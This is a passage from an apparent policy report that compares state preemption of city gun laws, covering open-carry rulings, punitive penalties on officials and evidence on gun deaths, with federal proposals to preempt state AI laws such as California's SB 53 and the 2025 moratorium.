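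The state Supreme Court had upheld Florida's open-carry ban in 2017, but *Bruen* later changed how courts judge gun laws. On September 10, 2025, a unanimous three-judge panel of the state's First District Court of Appeal reversed McDaniels' conviction and held the ban unconstitutional. The panel concluded that open carry was the usual way of bearing arms when the country was founded.

Florida's open-carry ban might well have survived under the approach the Ninth Circuit took fifteen months later, because Florida allows concealed carry. The two courts applied the Second Amendment to similar restrictions and reached opposite results. The US Supreme Court has not settled the question.

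Enforcement in Florida stopped quickly. On the afternoon of the ruling, leaders of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told officers not to detain or arrest anyone solely for carrying openly (*Information About Open Carry in Florida*, 2025). Five days after the ruling, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sent guidance to police and prosecutors statewide. His office's *Florida's Open Carry Laws following McDaniels v. State* (2025) explains that the ruling bound every trial court in Florida because no other appeals court there had considered the ban under the new test.

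Uthmeier agreed with the ruling, declined to seek a rehearing and said the office would no longer defend similar convictions. The memo advised police and prosecutors to leave peaceful open carriers alone. It also listed the limits that remained:

- It is still a crime to display a gun in a "rude, careless, angry, or threatening manner".
- People with felony convictions may not have guns.
- The state's list of places where guns may be off limits still applies.
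- Owners of private property may tell someone with a gun to leave. Refusing is armed trespass, a felony.

A day later, a lawyer for the state's police chiefs found that the list of places, which is part of Florida's law on concealed-carry licences, restricts handguns but does not expressly cover rifles and other long guns. The Florida Police Chiefs Association's *Additional Information to Open Carry Guidance Memorandum* (2025) concluded that police apparently could not enforce a ban on openly carrying long guns in those places. The omission had mattered less while open carry was generally illegal.

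A city could not close this gap even for its own buildings, because Florida's preemption clause covers administrative rules as well as ordinances. Palm Coast had asked whether it could keep people with concealed-carry licences from bringing guns into city buildings that were not on the state's list. The Florida Attorney General's *Municipalities, regulation of firearms* (2007) cited the preemption statute in reply. After the 2025 ruling, only the legislature could write new rules for the places where people might now carry openly.

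It did not do so in its 2026 regular session. About three weeks after the court's decision, Christine Hunschofsky, a Democratic representative from Parkland, filed a bill to keep guns out of legislative meetings, jails and police stations. She described it as closing a "perceived loophole", according to Central Florida Public Media's *Bill Seeks to Clarify Open Carry Ruling* (2025). In November she withdrew it and proposed another version. The Florida Senate's *SB 406* (2025), an identical bill by Senator Polsky, would have made it a crime to carry a weapon or firearm into certain locations. Both versions died in committee on March 13, 2026, the last day of the session. So did a House bill on firearm preemption, according to the Florida Senate.

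Florida's legislature passed a bill on armed security at places of worship, but NRA-ILA's *Florida* (2026), a summary of the session by the NRA's lobbying arm, mentions no new law on open carry.

The Florida court struck down the state's open-carry rule but left the preemption clause in force, so cities could not pass their own rules to replace it. Congress could create the same problem if it preempted state AI laws and a court later struck down the federal rules meant to replace them. States would still be unable to regulate AI until Congress acted. Congress could prevent this by writing the preemption clause to lapse if a court strikes down the federal rules.

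### One handgun in five places

A hypothetical 30-year-old from Pennsylvania with no criminal record and no carry licence wants to walk down an ordinary public street in each of five places with a loaded handgun in a belt holster. The traveller packs the gun away lawfully between stops.

| Stop | May the traveller carry openly? | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Yes. Outside Philadelphia, the state requires no licence for open carry. | State law, as Stabile describes it |
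| Philadelphia | No, not without risking arrest and conviction. A licence would make it legal. | A state law that covers only Philadelphia and is now before the state's Supreme Court |
| Jacksonville, Florida | Yes, in most public places. | The 2025 appeals court ruling, which the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office began to follow the same day |
| Los Angeles | No. The county is too large for open-carry licences. | State law, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in December 2026 |
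| Yreka, in Siskiyou County, California | No. A local open-carry licence would make it legal, but Reason reports that officials have never issued one. | The same state law |

No city council wrote any of these rules. Lancaster and Philadelphia are less than two hours apart by car, but their open-carry rules differ because the Pennsylvania legislature made them different. The same legislature forbids Philadelphia to write its own gun rules. To get uniform rules, a legislature has to make its own laws uniform as well as override those of its cities.

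The Pennsylvania justices could remove the difference between Lancaster and Philadelphia, but only the US Supreme Court or Congress could remove the one between California and Florida. Baird's lawyer told Paoletto they would ask the US Supreme Court to hear the case. If the Court took it and ruled that the Constitution protects open carry even where concealed carry is legal, the bans in New York, Illinois and other states would be in serious doubt too. State preemption laws, however strict, cannot affect bans in other states.

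## How states punish cities that pass gun rules

A city gun rule that state law makes void can stay on the books for years, and police can keep enforcing it until someone gets a court order. A city that loses an ordinary preemption case gives up the rule and pays its own lawyers, but the officials who voted for the rule pay nothing. Several states decided that this did too little to discourage cities, so they added penalties. Preemption backed by fines, damages, loss of funds, removal from office or criminal charges is called punitive preemption.

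Oklahoma passed the first such law on guns in 2003. Florida, Kentucky, Mississippi and Arizona have since passed harsher or more elaborate ones.

### Four penalty laws

| State | Who can start a case | Time to fix the rule | What the city or its officials can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (2011) | Anyone the rule harms, or a group whose members it harms | None | City: up to $100,000 in damages, plus the plaintiff's legal fees. Officials: a fine of up to $5,000 |
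| Kentucky (2012) | Anyone the rule harms, or a group whose members it harms | Six months for rules that already existed in 2012, none for later ones | City: the winner's legal and expert fees. Officials: a criminal charge |
| Mississippi (2014) | A resident or carry-licence holder whom the rule harms, after complaining to the attorney general | 30 days | Officials: up to $1,000 each, plus the plaintiff's legal fees |
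| Arizona (2016) | Any one state legislator | 30 days | City: its share of state tax revenue |

Under a Florida statute amended in 2011, a plaintiff who sues a city over a gun rule counts as the winner even if the city repeals the rule the next day. The court must void the rule and permanently bar the city from enforcing it, regardless of whether the council acted in good faith or on a lawyer's advice.

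Officials have somewhat more protection, because a judge may fine them only for a "knowing and willful" violation, but the city then generally cannot pay for their defence. An earlier draft, the Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 402* (2011), set the fine at $5,000 to $100,000 and required state prosecutors to pursue violators.

Florida's statute also still contains a clause letting the governor remove an official for a knowing violation, but a trial judge struck it down in 2019. Florida's constitution lets the governor suspend local officials and leaves permanent removal to the state Senate. The state did not appeal that part of the ruling, so no higher court in the case reviewed it.

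Kentucky's law is broader. It voids any local action that violates the statute "or the spirit thereof" (FindLaw, 2025), so officials have little idea of what it forbids. A violation counts as official misconduct. According to Giffords' *Preemption of Local Laws in Kentucky*, the more serious form is a Class A misdemeanour, which carries a maximum sentence of a year in jail. Kentucky is more even-handed than Florida about legal fees, which it awards to whichever side wins, so a city could in principle collect from a group that sued it and lost.

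Mississippi gives cities a chance to fix a rule before they can be sued over it. Under the version in Justia's *MS Code § 45-9-53* (2018), a person with a complaint must send evidence to the state attorney general, who has 30 days to investigate and tell the city what is wrong. The city then has 30 days to fix the problem, and the person can sue only if it doesn't. An elected official can avoid liability by showing they did not vote for the rule, or that they tried on the record to repeal or correct it.

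Arizona goes after the city's budget, as the White House has since threatened to do to states over their AI laws. Its law, known as S.B. 1487, covers violations of any state law, not just those on guns. The legislator who complains need not represent the city. The attorney general has 30 days to report one of three findings, which the Arizona Legislature's *Violations of state law by counties, cities and towns* sets out:

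- The local rule violates state law. The city has 30 days to fix it. If it does not, the state treasurer withholds the city's share of state taxes until it does.
- The rule may violate state law. The attorney general takes the case straight to the state Supreme Court, and the city must post a bond equal to the shared revenue it received in the previous six months.
- The rule does not violate state law, and the matter ends.

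The bond requirement therefore applies to cities with an arguable case. Under Arizona's separate gun preemption statute, a judge can fine a city up to $50,000 for a knowing violation, and an official can lose their job.

### How cities responded

Most cities gave in quickly. In Mississippi, one firearms instructor filed 34 complaints soon after the law passed. All but three of the localities changed or repealed their rules within the 30 days, and the other three gave in once they were in court. The law also affected Republican towns. Madison, a Jackson suburb with a Republican mayor, rewrote a seven-year-old ban on concealed weapons on public property within two months of a warning from the attorney general.

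In Kentucky, most enforcement of the state's preemption law came from a gun-rights group, the Kentucky Concealed Carry Coalition. It challenged fourteen local governments in the first year, and all but one repealed their rules before the case reached court. Hillview, a small city near Louisville, went to court over a 1996 ordinance that restricted concealed carry in city buildings. The trial court voided the ordinance but refused to make the city pay the group's $8,472.50 in legal fees. An appeals court held that the statute required payment, and Hillview settled for $9,250.

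The group also challenged an ordinance in Richmond, Kentucky, that required pawnshops to keep records of the guns they handled. To get the right to sue, its vice president staged a failed gun sale in a local pawnshop. Seven months after the lawsuit began, the city commissioners removed guns from the ordinance.

#### Tucson

Tucson had much more money at stake. A 2005 ordinance required its police to destroy most seized or unclaimed guns. In 2013 the state told cities to sell such guns to licensed dealers instead, but Tucson kept destroying them, about 4,800 by October 2016. That month Mark Finchem, a Republican legislator, filed a complaint under S.B. 1487.

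Arizona Attorney General Mark Brnovich found that Tucson's ordinance on destroying guns "may violate" state law. The city council refused to repeal it but suspended the destruction of guns until a court could rule. Brnovich took the case to the state Supreme Court the same day. By one estimate, the bond described in the statute would have exceeded Tucson's reserve fund by about $5 million.

The court ruled for the state in August 2017. In *State v. City of Tucson*, Pelander (2017) explained that a single legislator can force the attorney general to investigate but cannot control the finding, so the law did not give the legislature executive power. The court did not decide whether the state could constitutionally withhold the money. It also did not rule on the bond, according to Arizona Public Radio (2017).

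Tucson then had to choose between its ordinance and roughly $115 million in state revenue, more than a quarter of its general budget. Arizona Public Radio put the city's share higher, at $170 million a year. Steve Kozachik, a council member who had championed destroying guns, said it would be irresponsible to recommend anything but repeal, and the city repealed the ordinance.

In the law's first five years, legislators filed 22 complaints against 12 local governments, on subjects from plastic bags to holiday rentals. Arizona Agenda's *The most anti-city law, five years later* found that no city or county lost any shared revenue, because none could afford to risk it. Tucson's city attorney estimated that answering complaints had cost the city more than $1 million.

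Only three of the 22 complaints reached the Supreme Court, and the local rule survived in two of them. This shows that a complaint, or even a finding that a rule may be illegal, is poor evidence that the rule is illegal. It does not show that most of the challenged rules were legal, because cities presumably fought where they had the best chance. Paul Boyer, the Republican state senator who filed the first complaint, told Arizona Agenda he would now repeal the law if he could.

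### *Fried v. State*

After the Parkland shooting, thirty Florida municipalities, three counties and more than seventy elected officials sued the state over the penalties. They accepted that the legislature could preempt local gun rules, but argued that it could not punish officials for how they voted.

The cities relied mainly on legislative immunity, the principle that people cannot sue lawmakers over their lawmaking. The Florida League of Cities and Florida Association of Counties' *Brief of Amici Curiae Florida League of Cities* (2021) traces it to sixteenth-century England, where Richard Strode, a member of the House of Commons, went to prison for proposing legislation. The trial judge agreed with the cities in 2019. An appeals court reversed in 2021, and on January 19, 2023, the Florida Supreme Court upheld the fines, the damages and the ban on using public money to defend officials.

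The justices voted 5–1. WUSF's *Florida Supreme Court upholds a gun law that bans local restrictions* reported the vote as 4–1, but the opinion lists four justices who joined its author, Ricky Polston, and one who did not take part.

In *Fried v. State of Florida*, Polston (2023) reasoned that local officials' immunity in Florida comes from common law, or judge-made law, which a legislature can override by statute. Florida's legislature had done so by setting fines for officials who pass gun rules. The US Supreme Court has recognised immunity for local lawmakers, but Polston held that that immunity does not protect them from penalties under state law.

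The cities claimed a second kind of immunity, which protects governments from lawsuits over policy choices that are theirs to make. Polston answered that the state no longer let cities choose whether to pass gun rules.

Justice Jorge Labarga dissented. A judge would have to examine what an official was thinking when they voted to decide whether a violation was "knowing and willful", and Labarga considered that an improper intrusion by the courts into lawmaking.

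The decision settles the matter in Florida, but courts elsewhere might not follow it. Polston noted that Florida's constitution has no clause protecting legislators from lawsuits over what they say and do in the legislature. Forty-three state constitutions have one, and several state courts have read theirs to cover local officials.

### Local debates after the penalties

In 2011, Palm Beach County commissioners were drafting a ban on magazines that hold more than ten rounds. They dropped it when the legislature passed the penalties, because they could lose their jobs. Coral Gables gave up its proposed assault-rifle ban in 2018 after city officials considered the penalties, which they feared could cost the city millions of dollars.

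State law would have voided both bans anyway. As the legislature intended, the penalties stopped councils from passing rules that a court would have to strike down.

Fear of penalties or lawsuits has deterred Florida officials even from asking the state to act on guns, when they were proposing no local rule. After a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, a St. Petersburg council member asked colleagues to support a nonbinding resolution calling for a special session of the state legislature on gun violence. The council member withdrew it after the city attorney warned that it might bring penalties, and returned to the subject only after Florida's attorney general offered reassurance. Sarasota's commissioners all personally supported a resolution asking the legislature to consider tighter rules on assault rifles, but they abandoned it for fear of a lawsuit.

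Some of this was excessive caution by lawyers. Florida's statute penalises local gun regulation, and asking the state to change its own law is very different from regulating guns. But a part-time council member who faces a personal fine has good reason to listen to a cautious lawyer. The penalties therefore discouraged cities from trying to persuade the legislature, the only option that preemption leaves them.

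### Whether the penalties were necessary

Defenders of the penalties point out that Florida tried preemption without them for 24 years. In a brief in *Fried*, the National Rifle Association (2022) describes suing South Miami over an ordinance that required locking devices on guns stored in the city. The NRA took two years to get the ordinance struck down and recovered none of its costs. After the penalties passed, Tampa repealed a gun ordinance from 2009 and Tallahassee formally stopped enforcing one from 1988. The cities in *Fried* also told the court that local officials had avoided passing gun regulations because they feared the penalties.

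The complaint about cost is fair, because residents should not have to pay lawyers to get rid of a rule that their council had no power to pass. Requiring a city that loses in court to pay the winner's legal fees largely solves that problem without fining anyone personally.

South Miami is weaker evidence that cities knowingly broke the law. Giffords notes that in 2000 Florida's attorney general had also concluded that a rule on locking devices would not be preempted, because the statute did not mention storage. The appeals court disagreed, but a city council could have made the same mistake as the attorney general.

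Polston responded to worries about honest mistakes by saying that officials need only avoid knowing violations. The League of Cities and Association of Counties had already argued that the threat of punishment could lead officials to vote against a rule they believe is legal, or never propose it, because a judge might later disagree about both the rule and the official's state of mind.

Florida's penalties appear to have kept some counties from using a power they had. The state constitution lets counties require a background check and a waiting period of three to five days for gun sales on property open to the public. Some counties wanted to pass rules to enforce this, such as requiring records of sales, but were unsure whether they were allowed to. The NRA argued that they were not. The trial judge in the Florida case declared that they were, and neither side took that point to the Supreme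 Court.

Florida introduced legal fees, damages, fines and removal from office at once in 2011, so its record cannot show whether fees alone would have been enough. Mississippi's experience suggests that a warning and a month to respond can get rid of most old ordinances without a trial, although cities there knew they would face penalties if they refused. There is a strong case for making cities pay the people who successfully sue them, but a much weaker one for punishing individual officials, because the threat of punishment also deterred lawful rules and political speech.

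### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

Gun owners and gun-rights groups are still suing cities under preemption laws. In June 2026 the gun-rights group Firearms Policy Coalition was asking a Georgia court to rule without a trial against a Savannah ordinance on storing firearms, according to Knighton's *FPC Files Reply for Motion for Summary Judgement* (2026).

Ohio has become one of the more expensive states for a city to lose a lawsuit over its gun rules. Edwards reported in July that an Ohio city must pay a gun owner $300,000 under the state's preemption law (*City Told to Pay Gun Owner Six Figures for Violating His Rights*, 2026). That is three times Florida's limit on damages, though Florida's limit excludes legal fees. In September, Akron faced a lawsuit over a ban on guns in city parks (Knighton, *Ohio City Sued Over Gun Prohibition in City Parks*, 2026). Ohio legislators are now considering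 Senate Bill 278, which would add punitive damages, meaning money beyond the plaintiff's compensation. Knighton defends the idea in *How Ohio's Proposed Preemption Lawsuit Bill Baffles Critics* (2026), published on the pro-gun news site Bearing Arms.

By contrast, a Kentucky bill introduced in January 2026, HB 316, would let cities and counties write their own gun ordinances again, according to LegiPlex's *Kentucky House Bill HB316* (2026).

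St. Paul's approach, a gun ban that takes effect only if the legislature allows it, would be riskier in a state with Florida's penalties. Florida punishes officials for enacting a forbidden rule, even if nobody enforces it. If a Florida judge agreed with Judge Castro that a council breaks the law by passing such an ordinance, the members who voted for it could each be fined $5,000.

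## What gun preemption left unregulated or unenforced

When a state voids a city's gun rule and has no rule of its own on the same subject, nobody regulates that subject. This is a regulatory gap, and barring state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules would create one too. An enforcement gap arises when the police do not apply a written rule, either because it is void or because they choose not to.

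### Pennsylvania's cities and their legislature

Pennsylvania's legislature first barred local gun rules in 1974, extended the bar to ammunition in 1987 and broadened it again in 1993 over Governor Bob Casey's veto. Philadelphia and Pittsburgh nevertheless banned assault weapons and defended their bans in court, but lost in *Ortiz v. Commonwealth* (1996). Justice Kevin Brobson reviewed that decision in *Crawford v. Commonwealth* (2024).

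The cities argued in *Ortiz* that keeping the peace on their streets was an essential part of home rule. The state Supreme Court answered that Pennsylvania's constitution gives home-rule cities only the powers that the legislature has not denied them. Philadelphia also pointed out that the state's gun act treated it differently by requiring a licence for open carry only there. The court replied that the preemption clause applied throughout the state. The cities lost their bans, and the legislature did not enact a statewide ban to replace them.

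Pittsburgh tried again in 2019, after a gunman killed eleven people at a synagogue there. The state's preemption clause does not mention the use of guns, so the council wrote its main rule on assault weapons as a limit on using them in public. It also restricted large magazines and created extreme-risk orders, which let a judge temporarily take guns from someone likely to hurt themselves or others. In 2022 the state's Commonwealth Court held that the statute preempted the main provisions of all three ordinances.

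| Local rule | What the courts decided |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia and Pittsburgh: bans on assault weapons | Void (1996) |
| Erie: no guns in city parks | Void (2014) |
| Philadelphia: limits on where gun shops may open | Valid (2018) |
| Philadelphia: owners must report lost or stolen guns | Void (2022) |
| Pittsburgh: assault weapons, large magazines and extreme-risk orders | Main provisions void (2022) |
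| Philadelphia: no making gun parts with a 3D printer | Valid (2024), then appealed to the state Supreme Court |
| Lower Merion: operating conditions for gun dealers | Void (2025) |

#### *Crawford v. Commonwealth*

In October 2020, Philadelphia, the advocacy group CeaseFirePA and residents who had lost relatives to shootings challenged the preemption statutes. They said that without those statutes, cities would require permits to buy guns, limit buyers to one gun a month and create extreme-risk orders. The legislature had adopted none of these measures.

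The plaintiffs relied on three theories, and all six justices who decided the case in November 2024 rejected them:

- The residents claimed a constitutional right to defend themselves collectively through local laws. Brobson found no basis for such a right in the state constitution.
- They argued that the state had put them in danger by blocking measures that would have protected them. Brobson answered that even if Pennsylvania recognised this kind of claim, the harm would have to be a "fairly direct" result of what the state did. Passing a preemption statute did not directly cause a private person to shoot someone.
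- Philadelphia argued that the state had made it responsible for public health and then stopped it from dealing with a major cause of death. Brobson replied that the health statutes were about preventing disease and removing health hazards and gave cities no power to regulate guns.

Brobson accepted that gun violence was a serious problem and that some cities might justifiably think the state was doing too little, but he left it to the legislature to decide whether its response was adequate.

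Pennsylvania's main firearms act has more than 35 provisions by Brobson's count, including background checks, dealer licences and a ban on possession by people convicted of certain crimes. The regulatory gap is therefore limited to particular subjects, such as extreme-risk orders, and is often deliberate. According to ABC News' *Philadelphia loses lawsuit that sought greater power for the city*, Republican legislators and some Democrats have repeatedly voted down new restrictions. Supporters of those votes would call the result a policy of leaving gun owners alone. The cities complain that legislators from places with few shootings can block rules for places with many.

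The gap is clearer for guns in public buildings. Pennsylvania bans them in its Capitol and on state agency property, but Everytown says the state's preemption law stops local governments from banning them in town halls. Everytown cites the August 2013 shooting at the Ross Township municipal building, where a man killed three people. A ban would probably not have stopped someone intent on murder, but it could keep armed visitors out of heated meetings. The state has not explained why its own employees need that protection more than township employees do.

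#### Rules near the edge of the statute

Cities have had more success with rules on things that may not count as firearms. Philadelphia bans using 3D printers to make ghost gun parts, and the Commonwealth Court upheld the ban by four votes to three (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pa. appeals courts sides with Philadelphia’s ban on 3D-printed gun parts*, 2024). At the state Supreme Court's hearing in March 2026, the justices struggled to say when a part becomes a gun and whether making a gun differs from possessing one (Santoni, *Pa. Justices Wonder When Printed Parts Become Guns*, 2026). A Philadelphia judge has also upheld the city's ban on bump stocks and switches, devices that make a gun fire faster. WHYY's *Philadelphia gun bump stock ban upheld in court, defying previous legal defeats* calls the ruling a rare win.

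In 2023, Lower Merion, a Philadelphia suburb, used its zoning power to pass an ordinance that allowed gun dealers in only four districts and made them meet twelve conditions, including alarms, security cameras and smash-resistant windows. A trial judge voided most of the conditions, and the Commonwealth Court voided the rest. Wolf (2025), in *Firearm Owners Against Crime v. Lower Merion Township*, distinguished the ordinance from Philadelphia's zoning rule, which limited where gun shops could open but not how they did business.

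Several of Lower Merion's conditions only required dealers to submit plans for following existing law, such as the federal rule on background checks. Dealers must still follow those laws, so voiding the conditions removed a local check but left no regulatory gap. The township itself added the conditions on alarms, cameras and windows, and dealers there no longer have to meet them.

The legislature could fill the larger gaps without giving cities any power. Downard (2026), in *Gov. Shapiro and Democrats clinch control of Pa. House, Senate, governor's mansion*, reports that Democrats won both chambers and kept the governorship in November 2026, apparently ending 32 years of Republican leadership in the state Senate. Dean (2026), in *What the PA's Blue Wave Could Mean for Gun Reform*, expects the change could allow new state gun laws, including a ban on ghost guns. If the new majority passes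 them and keeps preemption, some of the rules Philadelphia wanted would apply statewide, including in rural counties that did not want them.

### Void rules that stay on the books

Tallahassee had old ordinances that restricted firing guns, including in city parks. After Florida added penalties to its preemption statute in 2011, the city's police department told officers not to enforce the ordinances. The city commission later considered repealing them but postponed the vote indefinitely. Two gun-rights groups, Florida Carry and the Second Amendment Foundation, sued the city and its leaders.

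In *Florida Carry v. City of Tallahassee* (2017), a state appeals court ruled for the city. It held that the penalties did not apply because leaving a void ordinance in the city code was not enacting a gun rule or causing anyone to enforce one.

The ruling is fair to commissioners who inherited the ordinances from earlier councils, but it leaves the public with a misleading code. A resident who looks up the rules finds a ban that no longer applies, and an officer who missed the department's instructions could make an unlawful arrest. Marking the ordinance in the code as void under state law would help both of them, even if the commission never voted on repeal.

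Police face a harder problem when nobody knows whether an ordinance is void. Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had criminal penalties for carrying guns in parks, firing them outside a range and failing to report a lost or stolen gun within two days. Gun owners sued to have a court review these ordinances before anyone charged them with breaking one. The state Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit 4–3, according to WHYY's *Court breathes new life into Harrisburg gun laws challenge*. Without that ruling, a gun owner might have had to risk arrest to find out whether the city's rules were valid.

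Valid local rules can go unenforced too. Florida's counties have had the constitutional power to require background checks since 1998, when 72 percent of voters approved it. Everytown cites a 2013 *Tampa Bay Times* report that found such rules existed but were ignored. So preemption was only one reason local gun rules had little effect in Florida.

### Sheriffs who decline to enforce state gun laws

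Some local governments have resisted state gun laws they consider too strict. In 2018 Effingham County, Illinois, declared itself a sanctuary for gun owners, and other counties copied the idea. After Democrats won control of Virginia's legislature in November 2019 and promised new gun laws, most of the state's counties passed "Second Amendment sanctuary" resolutions within a few months. In many of these resolutions, the county said it would not spend money enforcing laws it considered unconstitutional. Mark Herring, then Virginia's attorney general, advised that they had no legal effect.

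Herring was right that a county cannot cancel a state law, but a sheriff can often leave one unenforced even without a resolution. Police have too few officers to investigate every offence, so they choose which to pursue, and prosecutors choose which cases to bring. Courts seldom order an arrest. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court found that police kept some discretion even under a Colorado statute that directed them to arrest people who violated restraining orders. County voters also elect most sheriffs, so a governor usually cannot just replace one over a disagreement.

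A preemption clause does little about local officials who decline to enforce gun laws, because it takes away a power to make rules. A judge can void an ordinance, but a sheriff who assigns no deputies to look for illegal magazines leaves no ordinance to void. In 2023, after Illinois banned the sale of many semiautomatic guns and required existing owners to register theirs, dozens of sheriffs announced that they would not check whether residents had registered.

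Columbia County, Oregon, adopted an ordinance that would have barred local officials from enforcing most state and federal gun laws and fined those who did. In 2023 the Oregon Court of Appeals voided it under the state's gun preemption statute. The decision prevented the county from punishing deputies for enforcing state gun laws, but it did not require deputies to enforce them.

A state has more control when it gives local officials a specific duty. In 2018, Washington voters passed an initiative that required fuller background checks on buyers of semiautomatic rifles. When several sheriffs said they would not enforce it, Attorney General Bob Ferguson warned that police who refused to run the checks could be liable if a dangerous person bought a gun and used it. Officials have much less choice about running a required check than about which offences to investigate.

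Discretion over policing therefore helps places that want looser gun rules much more than those that want stricter ones. A rural sheriff can ignore a state ban on certain rifles, but a Philadelphia police chief who wants such a ban cannot arrest people who own those rifles legally. The chief can put more officers on cases that state law already covers, such as gun possession by people with serious convictions, but cannot create new offences. Preemption makes the written law more uniform, but enforcement can still differ from county to county.

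### Evidence on deaths and trafficking

Opponents of preemption argue that the regulatory gap causes deaths. The best-known studies of gun laws mostly measure things other than preemption, and the only one that includes local authority to regulate guns measures it crudely.

*State Gun Laws and Firearm-Related Homicides and Suicides, 2017-2022* (Cornell, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares gun deaths in each county with the scores Giffords gives each state in ten categories of gun law, including local authority to regulate guns. The comparison adjusts for characteristics such as age, race, poverty, education and income.

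In the 2022 analysis, counties in states that gave local governments more authority had lower rates of gun suicide (slope −0.112, p < .001). There was no such association for gun homicide (slope −0.001, p = .97). The slopes appear to be standardised. If so, a score for local authority one standard deviation higher was associated with a gun suicide rate about a ninth of a standard deviation lower. The association with gun suicide was more than twice as strong for local authority over guns in public places (−0.280) and over sales and transfers (−0.261).

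Even the modest result for suicide may have little to do with local power. States that let cities regulate guns also tend to have strict state laws. The categories of law overlapped so much that Cornell and colleagues had to analyse each one separately, so the score for local authority could reflect the effect of other laws. They also did not adjust for gun ownership, which strongly predicts gun suicide. Every county in a state received the same score, so the study had data on many counties but at most fifty different levels of local authority. Its very low p-value therefore probably overstates how certain the result is.

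Cities have mostly wanted power over guns to reduce street shootings, but the study found that local authority was associated with suicide and not with homicide. The study did not record which cities had passed gun rules, so this does not prove that such rules fail to prevent homicide.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, had a stronger design. The researchers followed gun deaths in all fifty states over four decades. They modelled each state's death rate partly from its rates in the previous two years, and estimated how the rate changed in the five years after a new law. They adjusted for factors including gun ownership, violent crime, incarceration, income inequality and which party controlled the state.

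The study covered ten policies, including background checks, waiting periods, age limits and rules on storing guns away from children. Most had small or uncertain effects individually. The exceptions included the storage rules, which were associated with about 6 percent fewer gun deaths. The most restrictive combination of policies was associated with 20 percent fewer gun deaths than the most permissive one (80 percent credible interval, 10 to 28 percent). The estimated probability that the restrictive combination reduced deaths was 0.99.

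This is good evidence that gun laws can matter, which makes it more plausible that preventing cities from passing them does harm. But preemption was not among the ten policies, and the estimates are for laws that covered a whole state. A city's waiting period would probably do less than a state's, because a buyer could drive to a shop outside the city. A city's storage rule would keep more of its effect, because it applies in the owner's home wherever the gun came from.

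The difference between local and statewide rules depends partly on how easily guns cross borders. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* (Liu, Siegel and Sen, 2022) studied 48 states from 2000 to 2019 with a model that gave nearby states more weight than distant ones. It found that laws requiring a permit to buy any gun were associated with 1.79 fewer gun deaths per 100,000 people within a state and 10.60 fewer across state lines.

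Those figures compare a scenario in which all 48 states have the permit law with one in which none does. Together they come to about 12.4 deaths per 100,000, more than the actual average of 10.8 during the period. The law could not prevent more deaths than occur, so the estimate is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The direction of the effect is more believable, because other research has found that guns used in crimes in strict states often come from states with weaker laws. Liu and colleagues also did not test preemption.

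Everytown comes closer to comparing preemption directly. It reports that, for every 100,000 residents, states with broad preemption exported 18.2 guns that were later used in crimes, while states that allowed local control exported 4.4. The figures come from a 2010 report by Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a campaign group.

Everytown describes no adjustment for other differences between the two groups that could help explain the fourfold difference. Its list of states that allow local control includes California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, all of which have strict state laws on gun sales. A trafficker looking for guns to resell would avoid those states whether or not their cities could pass their own gun rules. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of preemption from that of weak state gun laws.

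A better study would track deaths in cities before and after their state removed or restored their power to regulate guns, and compare the changes with those in similar cities elsewhere. Researchers would have many cases to examine, because more than thirty states adopted preemption during the decades that Schell and colleagues studied. They could also study the effect of restoring local power in Colorado, which repealed preemption in 2021. They would need to record which ordinances each change removed or allowed, because preemption removes nothing at first in a state with no local gun rules. Any effect there would come later, from blocking ordinances that councils might otherwise have passed, and those are much harder to count.

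## Which state AI laws the federal bills would override

Gun preemption left regulatory gaps where states voided city rules and wrote none of their own. Federal AI preemption could leave similar gaps, depending on which state laws a bill voids and which federal duties it creates. Proposals in Congress since 2025 differ widely on both points.

### The state laws at stake

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI developers, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The laws are California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026; New York's RAISE Act; and Illinois's SB 315, which was still waiting for the governor's signature in June but is now law.

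The California, New York and Illinois laws all require large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, called a safety framework, and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

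California's AB 2013 regulates training data, not catastrophic risk, so a federal bill could void the three frontier laws with or without voiding AB 2013.

The state laws on frontier AI are modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most ambitious state bills failed and that the ones that passed largely mirror what companies already do. For example, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

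The public would therefore lose fairly little if a federal bill overrode these laws as they stand. States would lose more if the bill also stopped them from passing stricter laws as models become more capable.

### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted in Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025). It exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt, and a later version also exempted generally applicable laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

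Most supporters of the moratorium said Congress would write federal AI rules later. Bullock doubted this, because once states could no longer regulate, Congress would have less reason to trade preemption for federal rules. Pennsylvania's experience with guns somewhat supports this worry. Fifty years after the legislature first preempted city gun rules, it still had not passed several measures Philadelphia wanted. However, many Pennsylvania legislators opposed those measures outright, whereas the moratorium's supporters said they wanted federal rules eventually.

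Removing state rules without replacing them can be reasonable. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut back its own regulation of them, because it decided that competition would serve passengers better. But the law left states free to regulate much else about aviation, including airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. Bullock objects to the moratorium because it combined a very broad ban with no federal policy.

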